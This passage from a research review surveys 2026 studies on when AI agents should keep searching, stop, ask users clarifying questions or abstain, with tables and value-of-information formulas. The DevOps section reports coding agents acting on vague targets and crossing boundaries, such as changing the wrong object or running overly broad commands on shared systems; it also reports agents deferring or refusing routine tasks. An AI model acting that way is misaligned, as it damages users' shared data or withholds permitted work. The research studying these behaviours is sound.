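On seven sets of questions, the full method beat the most accurate rival at this size, HiPRAG, by 2.2 points and averaged 1.13 searches per question, compared with HiPRAG's 1.89. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 1.1 points lower than HiPRAG but used less than half as many searches. Only 6.3 percent of its searches were redundant. It still searched on 46 percent of the questions that the model could answer from memory, so the first judgement, whether to search at all, improved less than the last. The tests used small models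 and short factual questions answered from Wikipedia, so the gains may not carry over to long research tasks.

### When the results keep failing

An agent may keep searching because it doesn't notice that its results are useless, or because it notices and carries on anyway. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) distinguished these causes by making the search tool fail on purpose. They used HotpotQA questions, each with its own set of ten paragraphs, and gave the agent eight actions in the ReAct format. A failed search returned a paragraph from an unrelated question. The tool could fail every time, never, only from the third result on, or only for the first one, two or three results, so neither giving up at once nor persisting forever was always right.

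After each result, the researchers asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful or useless. The agent never saw this exchange, so the question could not affect the run. Every model whose judgements they recorded labelled a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time.

They then counted how often the agent answered after five such judgements in a row instead of using up its eight actions. They also tested a rule, enforced by the harness, that removed the search actions after five useless results, so the agent could only answer. The last two columns show average success over all six patterns of failure.

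| Model | Answered after five useless results | Success alone (%) | Success with the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 122 | 19.2 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 282 | 26.3 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 292 | 44.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 284 | 50.9 | 57.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | at most 2 of 284 | 50.1 | 59.8 |
| Search-R1 | 29 of 165 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | at most 36 of 65 | 63.2 | 65.3 |

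The counts for the two Claude models are less exact because their judgements come from a separate run with the rule. Sonnet 5 attempted only 100 questions, and its overall gain could be due to chance. Search-R1, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning to search, also labelled most genuine results useless, so its count is hard to interpret.

Continuing to search was usually a mistake. When the harness made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after five useless results, it answered 114 of 284 questions correctly from what it already knew. Overestimating the value of further searches does not fully explain why models kept searching, because Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

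The researchers tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt. Telling the models they could answer from memory had little effect on two of the three smallest and made the third, Qwen3-8B, stop early whether or not the tool was about to recover. When these three models were told they had eight actions, they mostly answered on the eighth, and when the limit rose to sixteen, they waited for the sixteenth. Stating the five-result rule in words helped only some models, and only partly. Even when the prompt included a running count of useless results, the smallest models did not use it to decide when to stop.

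Stating the limit raised success, in some cases as much as the enforced rule or more. Qwen2.5-7B reached 32.8 percent with the stated limit alone and 37.5 percent with both. An agent that always waits for the deadline can therefore score well, but it runs every search up to that point. The enforced rule saves searches, and for most models it needs no extra model call because the harness can read the judgement from the agent's written thoughts.

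The pattern also held on FEVER, the fact-checking test, and when the failed results were on topic, although the models were worse at recognising those results as useless. But the rule's threshold of five suits tools that recover within three failures. When the tool recovered only after the fifth failure, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success by 21 points.

### Sequential testing

Zhang and colleagues compare their rule to *sequential testing*, which the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1945. An ordinary test fixes the number of observations in advance. A sequential test checks after every observation whether the evidence is already strong enough to stop. For a search tool that may have failed, the evidence after *n* results is the ratio

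Λₙ = ∏ᵢ P(*x*ᵢ | the tool has failed) / P(*x*ᵢ | the tool works),

where *x*ᵢ is the *i*th result, useful or useless. The agent gives up on the tool when Λₙ rises above an upper limit *A*, trusts it when Λₙ falls below a lower limit *B*, and otherwise searches again. If *a* is the acceptable chance of abandoning a working tool and *b* the acceptable chance of trusting a failed one, the limits are roughly *A* = (1 − *b*)/*a* and *B* = *b*/(1 − *a*).

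Suppose a failed tool returns useless results 99 percent of the time and a working one 60 percent, because many queries find nothing useful. Each useless result then multiplies the ratio by 1.65, and five in a row raise it to about 12. With both error rates at 5 percent, *A* is 19, so the agent should abandon the tool after the sixth. One useful result divides the ratio by 40, so it makes sense for the enforced rule to restart its count at that point. The comparison with Wald's test is loose, because the test assumes that the tool either works or doesn't throughout, while these tools could recover, and because Zhang and colleagues chose five by trying different values on 100 practice questions.

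The test also leaves out the price of a search and the benefit of finding the answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, include both in a model of an agent looking for a missing detail in old records. Let *p* be the chance that the records contain the detail and *α* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

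*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ).

The chance of finding the detail, *q*(*k*), shrinks with each failed search, because the detail looks less likely to be there. Another search is worth making while *q*(*k*) × *G* > *c*, where *G* is what finding the detail would save and *c* is the resources the search uses. This product is a simple case of the value of information.

In the example, the agent has already asked a person and can search while it waits. With *p* = 0.6, *α* = 0.5, *G* = 3 and *c* = 0.1, the chance of success falls from 30 percent on the first search to 4 percent on the fifth and 2 percent on the sixth, so the agent should stop after five failures. The enforced rule uses the same number by coincidence. The same formula gives a limit of two failures for a thorough search tool (*α* = 0.9) and eleven for a poor one (*α* = 0.1).

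### Searching too little

The smallest models search too little. On HotpotQA, Liu, Sun and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B searched 1.72 times per question and Qwen3-32B searched 3.02 times, although the smaller model stores less knowledge. The smaller model's answers scored 42.3 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct ones, compared with 60.3 for the larger model.

The usual remedy is to train the small model on successful runs by the large one. This raised the score to 47.9, but the number of searches rose only to 1.89. The large model sometimes answers from memory, and the small one learns to do the same without having the knowledge. Of 66 questions that the small model got wrong after training and the large one got right, 33 were cases where the small model misremembered facts or distrusted correct results, and 23 were cases where it searched poorly or too little. Some questions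 fell into both groups.

Liu and colleagues then kept only the training runs in which the large model looked up everything it used, and dropped those with phrases such as "I remember". A small model trained on the remaining runs searched 2.47 times per question and scored 57.6, close to the 58.2 of Qwen3-8B. The small model took about 3 seconds per question, while the 32-billion-parameter model took about 10. On BrowseComp-Plus, the small model scored about 10 with or without the filtering.

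Liu and colleagues also tested whether a small model could save searches by answering from memory only when it was confident. A separate classifier used the model's internal activity to estimate how likely the model was to know the answer to each query. When the models skipped the search for the 10 percent of queries with the highest estimates, Qwen3-32B lost 0.6 points and the small model lost 15. They conclude that small models should always search. The test is somewhat unfair, though, because the small model had just been trained never to rely on its memory.

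Larger models stop too early as well. *HALT* (2026) uses a signal that marks when the retrieved evidence covers the question. A 7-billion-parameter agent stopped before that point on 51 to 79 percent of questions, depending on the dataset. Some of those answers may still have been right, since the model could have known the missing part. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a similar finding from SeekBench, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered without enough evidence in 76.5 percent of runs.

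*CAVEAT* (2026) reports that a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped searching early. In all 50 of its failed runs on the hardest version of a shopping test, the model stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the requirements but was not the best one. Stopping at the first acceptable option is reasonable when the order of results is neutral, but in a shop the seller controls that order.

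### A rule for stopping

The same agent can search too much on one question and too little on the next, so no fixed number of searches will suit both. The evidence favours a rule that depends on what the searches have found, with the harness enforcing the part that models tend to neglect:

```
useless = 0
repeat up to H times:
    output = model(history)
    if output contains an answer or an abstention:
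        return it
    results = search(query in output)
    history = history + output + results
    if results add something the question still needs:
        useless = 0
    else:
        useless = useless + 1
    if useless = k:
        withdraw the search tool
```

Once the harness withdraws the tool, the model has to answer or abstain. The number *k* should depend on how often the tool recovers, how likely a search is to find information that exists, and how much a search costs. The limit *H* remains as a backstop, and it can be high if the count of useless results ends most hopeless searches first.

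The test for usefulness should reject on-topic results that repeat known facts, as well as unrelated paragraphs. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested were less reliable at recognising useless results that were on topic, and the long searches that Liu, Mao and colleagues studied often continued after new evidence had stopped turning up. To guard against stopping too early, the harness could also check that the retrieved text covers every part of the question before it accepts an answer.

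Whether to search depends on the model. A large model can safely answer some questions from memory, and training like Tang and colleagues' can teach it which ones. For a small model, searching first is the better default, and if the search tool fails, abstaining is safer than guessing. Each part of this rule has some support, but none of these studies tested the parts together, and most of the evidence comes from factual questions with short answers. Searching also can't supply what only the user knows, such as which Georgia they meant.

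## Asking a person: what a question is worth and when to put it

A clarifying question is one that the agent puts to a person because the task leaves something out. It can supply facts that no search will find, but it interrupts someone who might have been happy with a sensible guess. The agent has to judge whether the answer is worth the interruption and when in the run to ask. (A permission prompt interrupts a person too, but to get approval for an action rather than a missing fact.)

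### Value of information

The usual way to judge whether a question is worth asking is to estimate its *value of information*, which Ronald Howard described in *Information Value Theory* (1966). This is the result the agent can expect if it learns the answer before acting, minus the result it can expect from the best action available now.

Suppose a user asks for a quarterly report without specifying fiscal or calendar quarters, and the agent puts the probability that the user means fiscal quarters at 0.6. The right report is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If the agent builds the fiscal report without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it asks first, it will build the right report, so the expected value is 10. The question is worth 10 − 6 = 4, and the agent should ask if interrupting the user would reduce the value of the result by less than 4.

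For any question, the calculation is

value = Σ P(answer) × (best expected result given that answer) − (best expected result now).

An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. If the agent would build the fiscal table whatever the reply, asking who will read the report is worth nothing, however much the agent learns. The value of a question also depends on the stakes. If the right table were worth only 1, the question would be worth 0.4, although the agent would be just as unsure. A rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 70 percent confident" doesn't account for the stakes.

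*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the formula into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then considers several multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, predicts the answers to each and re-estimates the probabilities for each predicted answer. It asks the question whose value most exceeds the penalty for asking it, or acts if no question's value exceeds its penalty.

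One test was a guessing game that mixed animals with medical diagnoses. A correct guess earned 1 point for an animal and 10 for a diagnosis. Under the rival rules, the model either asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until it reported enough confidence. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score after subtracting the penalty for its questions.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best rival |
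|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

The competing methods had an advantage because Dong and colleagues tried nine settings and kept the best one at each cost. Still, the last row shows a real weakness. An agent with accurate probabilities would not do worse on average than one that never asks, so the model's probabilities were probably inaccurate and led the formula to overestimate what the answers would add.

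The calculation also changes if the user can send the table back. Suppose a correction lowers the value to the user by *r*, because they have to read the wrong table, reply and wait for a new one. The agent guesses wrong 40 percent of the time, so acting at once is worth 10 − 0.4*r*. Asking is worth 10 minus the burden of the question. With *r* = 5, a question is worth asking only if that burden is less than 2, half the earlier limit.

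In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) include corrections in a similar method called REVOIR. They tested it on ambiguous questions with simulated users. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR was the only method that reduced the total number of questions and corrections. On cooking tasks with hidden preferences, where corrections were not possible, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Guessing first makes sense only when a wrong guess is easy to correct, which rules out actions like sending the nine notices in the meeting example.

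### Tasks with a detail missing

An underspecified task lacks information needed to do what the person wants. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such tasks by removing details from complete ones in three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which has short tasks that use online tools and databases; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; and SWE-Bench Pro, which uses repairs to real software. They sorted the missing information into four kinds.

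| Kind | What the agent lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary": for whom, and how long? |
| Constraint | A rule, threshold or method | "List top customers": by revenue or by count? |
| Input | The right file, data source or tool | "Use the latest dataset": which one, and where is it? |
| Context | Background knowledge | "Send the report to the team": which team? |

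A language model first marks each piece of information that could come out of the instructions. It scores the piece as 0, 0.5 or 1 for *criticality* (how badly the task goes wrong if the agent uses the wrong value) and for *guessability* (how easily the agent could work out the value). The priority of a piece is

criticality × (1 − guessability).

The name of a required output file may score 1, because the agent cannot guess it and the task fails without it. An input file the agent could find by listing a folder scores 0.5 at most. The model then deletes one or two pieces and adjusts the wording so the instructions still read naturally.

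Agents next attempt each altered task several times. Pu and colleagues call a task *outcome-critical* if every attempt fails, *divergent* if results vary and *benign* if the agents reliably fill the gap themselves. They discard alterations that create a different but complete task. For example, if the original task asked for users aged 18 to 34, the altered version "Find me all users" is still a clear request. This leaves 285 altered tasks.

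Deleting a detail from a task did less harm than replacing it with a vague phrase such as "the file". On 233 candidate tasks from TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6 percent when the detail was deleted and 19.2 percent when it was replaced. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents notice an obvious gap but guess confidently at what a vague phrase means.

They then gave agents a tool called `ask_user`. Another language model, which had the original instructions, played the user. The table shows the percentage of 100 MCP-Atlas tasks that each agent solved in at least one of three runs. The last column is the gain from asking, in percentage points, divided by the total number of questions.

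| Model | Full instructions | Detail missing, no questions | Detail missing, questions allowed | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 0.15 |

Asking questions recovered much, but not all, of the lost success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points, but Sonnet asked 186 questions and GPT-5.2 about 480. The agents were told in their instructions that critical information might be missing, so they probably asked more than they would in ordinary use.

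Gain per question is a useful measure of waste but a poor target, because an agent can score well by asking only when the need is obvious. Gemini 3 Pro had the study's highest gain per question, 0.24, on TheAgentCompany, where it asked in only 18 percent of runs and its success rate rose by just 4.8 points. By Howard's reasoning, an agent should keep asking as long as the benefit of the next question outweighs the burden of asking it, even if that lowers the average.

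The gains came mostly from tasks where the agent needed the missing detail. On outcome-critical MCP-Atlas tasks, asking questions raised GPT-5.2 from 14 to 76 percent. On benign ones, its score fell from 95 to 85 percent, a drop of only two tasks. The benefit also varied by benchmark and model. In software repair, questions raised GPT-5.2 from 69 to 91 percent but left Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 79 percent.

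### When the answer arrives

An answer can lose value as the agent does more work without it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a bound:

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

Here VOI(*t*) is the value of an answer that arrives at time *t*, and *C*(*t*) is the share of the work that already depends on the missing fact. In the report example, the question was worth 4 at the start. If the agent has based half its work on fiscal quarters, *C* is 0.5 and the answer is worth at most 2. If asking has a downside of 3, it was worthwhile at the start but no longer is.

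The bound assumes that the agent cannot undo committed work, which holds better for sent emails than for tables. Gulati and colleagues define *C* as a share of the actions taken so far, so if the first action depended on the missing fact, *C* would already be 1 and the answer would be worthless. The bound makes more sense if *C* is a share of the whole job.

They expected a missing goal to harm a run early, because almost every later step depends on the goal. They expected missing inputs to matter more gradually, since an agent can find some of them by exploring. To test this, they took 84 of the altered tasks from LHAW and removed the agents' ability to ask. Instead, a message supplied the missing fact after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the number of actions the agent needed with full instructions. A typical message began "By the way, I should have mentioned". For comparison, they also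 ran the agents with full instructions, and with the altered instructions but no clarification. They tested four models, one of them only on MCP-Atlas, for a total of 6,048 runs.

The table shows the percentage of cases solved in at least one of three runs, depending on when the missing fact arrived. Each case is one task attempted by one model.

| Benchmark and missing fact | Cases | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
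|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
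| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 19 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 29 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that supplying a missing goal helps almost only at the start, while supplying a missing input stays useful until about halfway. The conclusion about goals rests on MCP-Atlas, where agents solved 78 percent of cases when given the goal 10 percent of the way through and 40 percent without it. One of these tasks asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. The user wanted CSV, a plain table, but the models guessed JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. By the halfway point, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions to correct the mistake.

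The drop from 78 to 50 percent on this curve is a difference of only five cases out of 18. MCP-Atlas tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10 percent mark falls at the first or second action. The result is good evidence for settling the goal before starting a short task, but it doesn't show that a long task has the same narrow window for asking.

The evidence that inputs keep their value until halfway is weaker. On MCP-Atlas, supplying an input 30 or 50 percent of the way through a run solved only about one more case than never supplying it. The benefit is clearer on SWE-Bench Pro, but there it lasts to the end. Agents solved 75 percent of cases when the input came at the 90 percent mark and 63 percent without it, and late goals and constraints also helped. These results contradict another of the paper's conclusions, that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none. Late answers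 may still have helped because an agent can often rewrite its code.

The other results add little. On TheAgentCompany, agents failed most tasks even with full instructions, so timing could hardly matter. Only 5 cases on MCP-Atlas and 12 on SWE-Bench Pro involved missing context, too few for a reliable curve.

An agent also wastes work when an answer comes late. Gulati and colleagues looked at the actions agents took before the answer arrived and counted those that did not appear in runs with full instructions. On TheAgentCompany, the share of such actions rose from zero when the answer came at the 10 percent mark to 21.7 percent when it came at the 90 percent mark. On SWE-Bench Pro, their number rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures are upper limits on the wasted work, because some of the extra actions were useful exploration.

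In a further 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks, three models could choose for themselves when to ask.

| Model | Sessions with a question (%) | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52 | 43% of the run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 50% of the run |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | None |

By the MCP-Atlas curve, the two models that asked questions asked them far too late to help with a missing goal. But supplying the goal early made no measurable difference on TheAgentCompany, so we can't conclude from these sessions that earlier questions would have led to more successes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less often and later than GPT-5.2, but succeeded in 11 percent of its sessions, compared with 3 percent for GPT-5.2.

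Newer models also ask fairly rarely, and often about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unstated. On tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent. Of the 609 questions from all models, 24 percent were about something the user had left out and 53 percent were about something the user had already stated. Nine percent of the users' answers conflicted with the task, and the agents scored 0.14 in cases with such an answer, compared with 0.29 in the others. The worked example assumes that the user answers correctly, so it overstates the value of asking when answers can be wrong.

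Asking at the first step isn't always best, as the question about the screen in the meeting example showed. A reasonable policy is for the agent to settle the goal at once and ask about other details when it knows they matter, but before it does much work that depends on them.

### Searching and working while the question waits

An agent can often look for a missing fact itself, or do other work while it waits for an answer. Wang and colleagues' model of an agent searching old records also covers this choice. In one example, the agent only has the missing detail left to find, and the person is available half the time. Each period of delay costs 1, an answer costs 1 and a search costs 0.1. The best time to ask depends on the cost of sending the question.

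| Cost of sending the question | When to ask |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | At once, then search while waiting |
| 3 | After one failed search |
| 8 | After three failed searches |
| 60 | After six failed searches |

An agent that has other work to do should often ask sooner. Suppose a purchasing agent needs to know the longest delivery time its manager will accept, and it still has to calculate the cost of each offer. If it asks now, the manager can answer while it calculates, whereas a search would delay the calculation. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a single search has a 50 percent chance of finding the missing detail. An agent with no other work should search first, and the person answers half the time. An agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately, and the person answers 75 percent of the time. An agent that asks fewer questions is therefore not always better designed.

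When several agents share one person's attention, each gets less of it. For example, one agent may be handling an urgent purchase whose missing detail is probably in the records, while another handles a less urgent one whose detail probably isn't. Their manager should answer the urgent question first. But if a third agent also needs an answer that only the manager can give, the manager should start with the less urgent purchase, because the agent handling the urgent one will probably find the detail itself, leaving the manager free to answer the third.

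Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each question on its own can always give the best order. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 percent of the best possible and 18 to 31 percent below that of three simpler rules. But the method requires the probability that each search will succeed, and it assumes that every answer is correct.

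### The price of an interruption

All of these calculations depend on how much the person's attention is worth, which an agent rarely knows. Pu and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would respond to a description of the user. They added different notes to its instructions and ran it 300 times with each note on the altered MCP-Atlas tasks. The gain in the table is the rise in the share of task checkpoints passed, compared with runs without questions.

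| Note about the user | Questions | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| None | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting beside the agent to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The agent asked fewer questions when a note said the user was busy, and it succeeded somewhat less often as a result. Additional questions also helped less. With Sonnet, the 124 questions put to the busy user added about 0.13 points each, the 62 more it asked without a note added about 0.11 each, and the 80 further questions put to the waiting user added only about 0.03 each. The agent was sensible about where it asked less, averaging 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical tasks with the waiting user and 0.22 on benign tasks with the busy one.

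A firm limit reduces an agent's questions more reliably than an instruction to ask less. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on customer service and shopping tasks, with simulated users who revealed details only when asked. Each question carried a penalty of 1, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable, as when the agent could have looked up the answer. Telling agents to ask sparingly lowered the total penalty by only 16 percent, while limits enforced by the program lowered it much more.

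| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost (%) | Loss of task score (points) | Share of the gain from asking that remained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 7.1 | 49 |
| 2 | 52 | 4.0 | 71 |
| 3 | 36 | 2.8 | 80 |

The agents kept 86 to 94 percent of their total score under these limits, but this understates the limits' effect because the agents could earn much of that score without asking anything. The last column shows that agents allowed a single question kept only half of the points that questions could add. Beyond the third question, each unit of the user's attention added about 1.8 points, roughly half the average. A user who would give up more than 1.8 points to save a unit of attention is better off with a limit of three questions.

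The right limit on questions depends on how well a model asks them. On telephone-support tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. The number of questions is only a partial measure of annoyance. When two conversations had the same number, human judges found the one that demanded more attention more tiring 75 percent of the time. Pointless questions accounted for most of the difference, and the length of the questions mattered little.

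Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues also tried a rule based on the value of information, but it did not reduce the demand on the user's attention, and the task score fell by two points. The rule estimated how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs, not how much it would improve the outcome, so this result need not conflict with those of Dong and colleagues. An answer can be informative without changing the outcome, as in the example of the question about the report's readers.

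Questions may also affect how carefully people check the result. In a user study, *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered clarifying questions spent less time reviewing the model's response and were more willing to use it unchanged. They were also more likely to leave an error uncorrected if it concerned something the model had asked about. A user who has just told the agent to use fiscal quarters may assume that the quarters in the report are right, even if the agent has put the wrong months in them.

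## How often agents ask, guess or hold back, and how they are trained to ask

When an instruction is vague, an agent can ask what it means, guess, or stop without doing anything. Experiments find that agents often guess, even where a wrong guess would do damage. Several research groups have begun training models to ask useful questions instead, so far mostly with small models and simulated users.

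### Guessing at the target

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software, where one command can delete data that many people share. They wrote 69 routine tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, and based each on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. They then varied the wording in three ways:

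- **Intent**, at four levels, from a fully stated action to one stripped of context.
- **Target**, at four levels, from a unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius**, or how far the damage from a mistake would spread, at two levels: a contained system or a shared one.

The combinations give 32 wordings per task and 2,208 prompts in all. The tools, the files and the correct action stayed the same, so any change in an agent's behaviour came from the wording. The agents ran without permission prompts.

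A program compared the system's state before and after each run. An agent crossed a boundary if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required, for example by using too broad a command. A run was a safe success if the agent took the intended action and nothing else. If the agent took no action, a language model classified its last message as *asking* (a question the user could answer), *refusing* (openly declining) or *deferring* (stopping with only an analysis, a plan or a trial run). A person who labelled 100 of these messages agreed with the model on 85.

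The table shows the percentage of runs with each result. Every run in which the agent acted was either a safe success or crossed a boundary.

| Model | Harness | Acted | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Asked | Deferred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | OpenCode | 47.7 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 48.4 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
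| Codex-5.1-mini | OpenCode | 57.5 | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 25.7 | 2.5 |
| Codex-5.1-mini | Codex | 48.1 | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4 | OpenCode | 83.0 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

Only the model differs across the three OpenCode rows, and it made a large difference. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 percent of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3 percent. The effect of the harness depended on the model. Moving Haiku to Claude Code added only six percentage points, while moving Codex-5.1-mini from OpenCode to Codex tripled its rate of asking. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask, but did not test this.

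Codex-5.1-mini's extra questions did not reduce its boundary violations, which occurred in about 32 percent of runs under both harnesses. Its safe successes fell by ten percentage points and its deferrals by seven, so on balance the questions replaced correct actions and harmless stops rather than bad guesses. DeepSeek-v4 acted on almost everything, so it had both the most safe successes and the most violations.

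Agents crossed a boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and harness. The paper's abstract gives this as the range for all runs, but that range was 27.0 to 46.3 percent.

Unclear targets reduced safe successes the most, from 67.9 percent of the cases where agents acted when the target was unique to 8.6 percent when it was vaguest. Vague intent reduced them from 50.9 to 29.4 percent. Agents did ask more often as the target became less clear, probably because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant.

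Blast radius, or how far damage could spread, made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs on contained systems and 64.0 percent on shared ones, although higher stakes should make asking more valuable. Agents did more than the task required most often on the two groups of tasks that changed running systems, in 59.8 and 77.2 percent of runs, compared with at most 37.6 percent on the other seven groups.

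### Missing goals, context and rules

A user may also leave out what the agent should produce or what it must not do. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, including setting access permissions and transcribing audio. Each task has a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI and GLM-5.3) ran each version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

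Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how the agents would have done with answers, Huang, Li and colleagues replaced the result of each run that included a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness when the instructions were complete. The table gives percentages of runs. Success means finishing the task and obeying its constraints.

| Version of the task | Finished | Obeyed constraints | Success | Estimated success with answers |
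|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Agents mostly failed to finish when they had no goal. When the context was unclear, they used 166,000 to 181,000 tokens per run instead of 107,000, perhaps because they were looking for the right source. Without the constraints, they finished as often as usual but almost always broke a rule.

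The zero in the last row is partly a product of the design, since an agent can obey an unstated rule only by luck or by asking, but agents also hardly ever asked. Answers would have raised success from zero to only 3.2 percent, and agents succeed 76.5 percent of the time with complete instructions, so they must have asked in roughly 4 percent of the runs with a missing rule. The same reasoning gives about 30 percent when the goal was missing. Agents seem to notice a missing goal much more often than a missing rule.

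In this experiment, the rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models, the reverse of the pattern in the DevOps tasks. Most of the variation came from one harness, NullClaw, whose agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three harnesses. Across those runs, NullClaw's success rate was 2.3 points below Codex's when nobody replied, but 6.4 points above it in the estimate that assumes questions are answered. A benchmark that leaves questions unanswered therefore penalizes agents that ask. The estimate favors these agents too much, because it assumes that one question recovers everything the user left out.

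### Telling when to hold back

An agent could look careful in both of these tests by asking all the time. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks in simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other has a single change that gives it a reason not to, such as a missing detail, conflicting instructions or a tool that fails partway through. In one of these changed tasks, the agent has to confirm that a policy document is the 2024 version, and the file is labelled 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

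An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the first task and either refuses or asks on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random passes at most a quarter of the pairs. Language models generated the tasks. Three people each checked the same 100 pairs and judged 94 to 98 percent of them well designed.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested 17 models, each in one of four harnesses. On average, the models were right on 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1 percent of the tasks they should not have, and they passed 45.7 percent of the pairs. The two best models reached almost the same score in different ways.

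| Model | Right when it should act (%) | Right when it should hold back (%) | Pairs passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 |

Models that got better at carrying out tasks did not consistently get better at holding back. Later Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back. Models were also no more cautious when a task would change data than when it only called for a report, which is consistent with the DevOps study, where they did not adjust their behavior to the blast radius.

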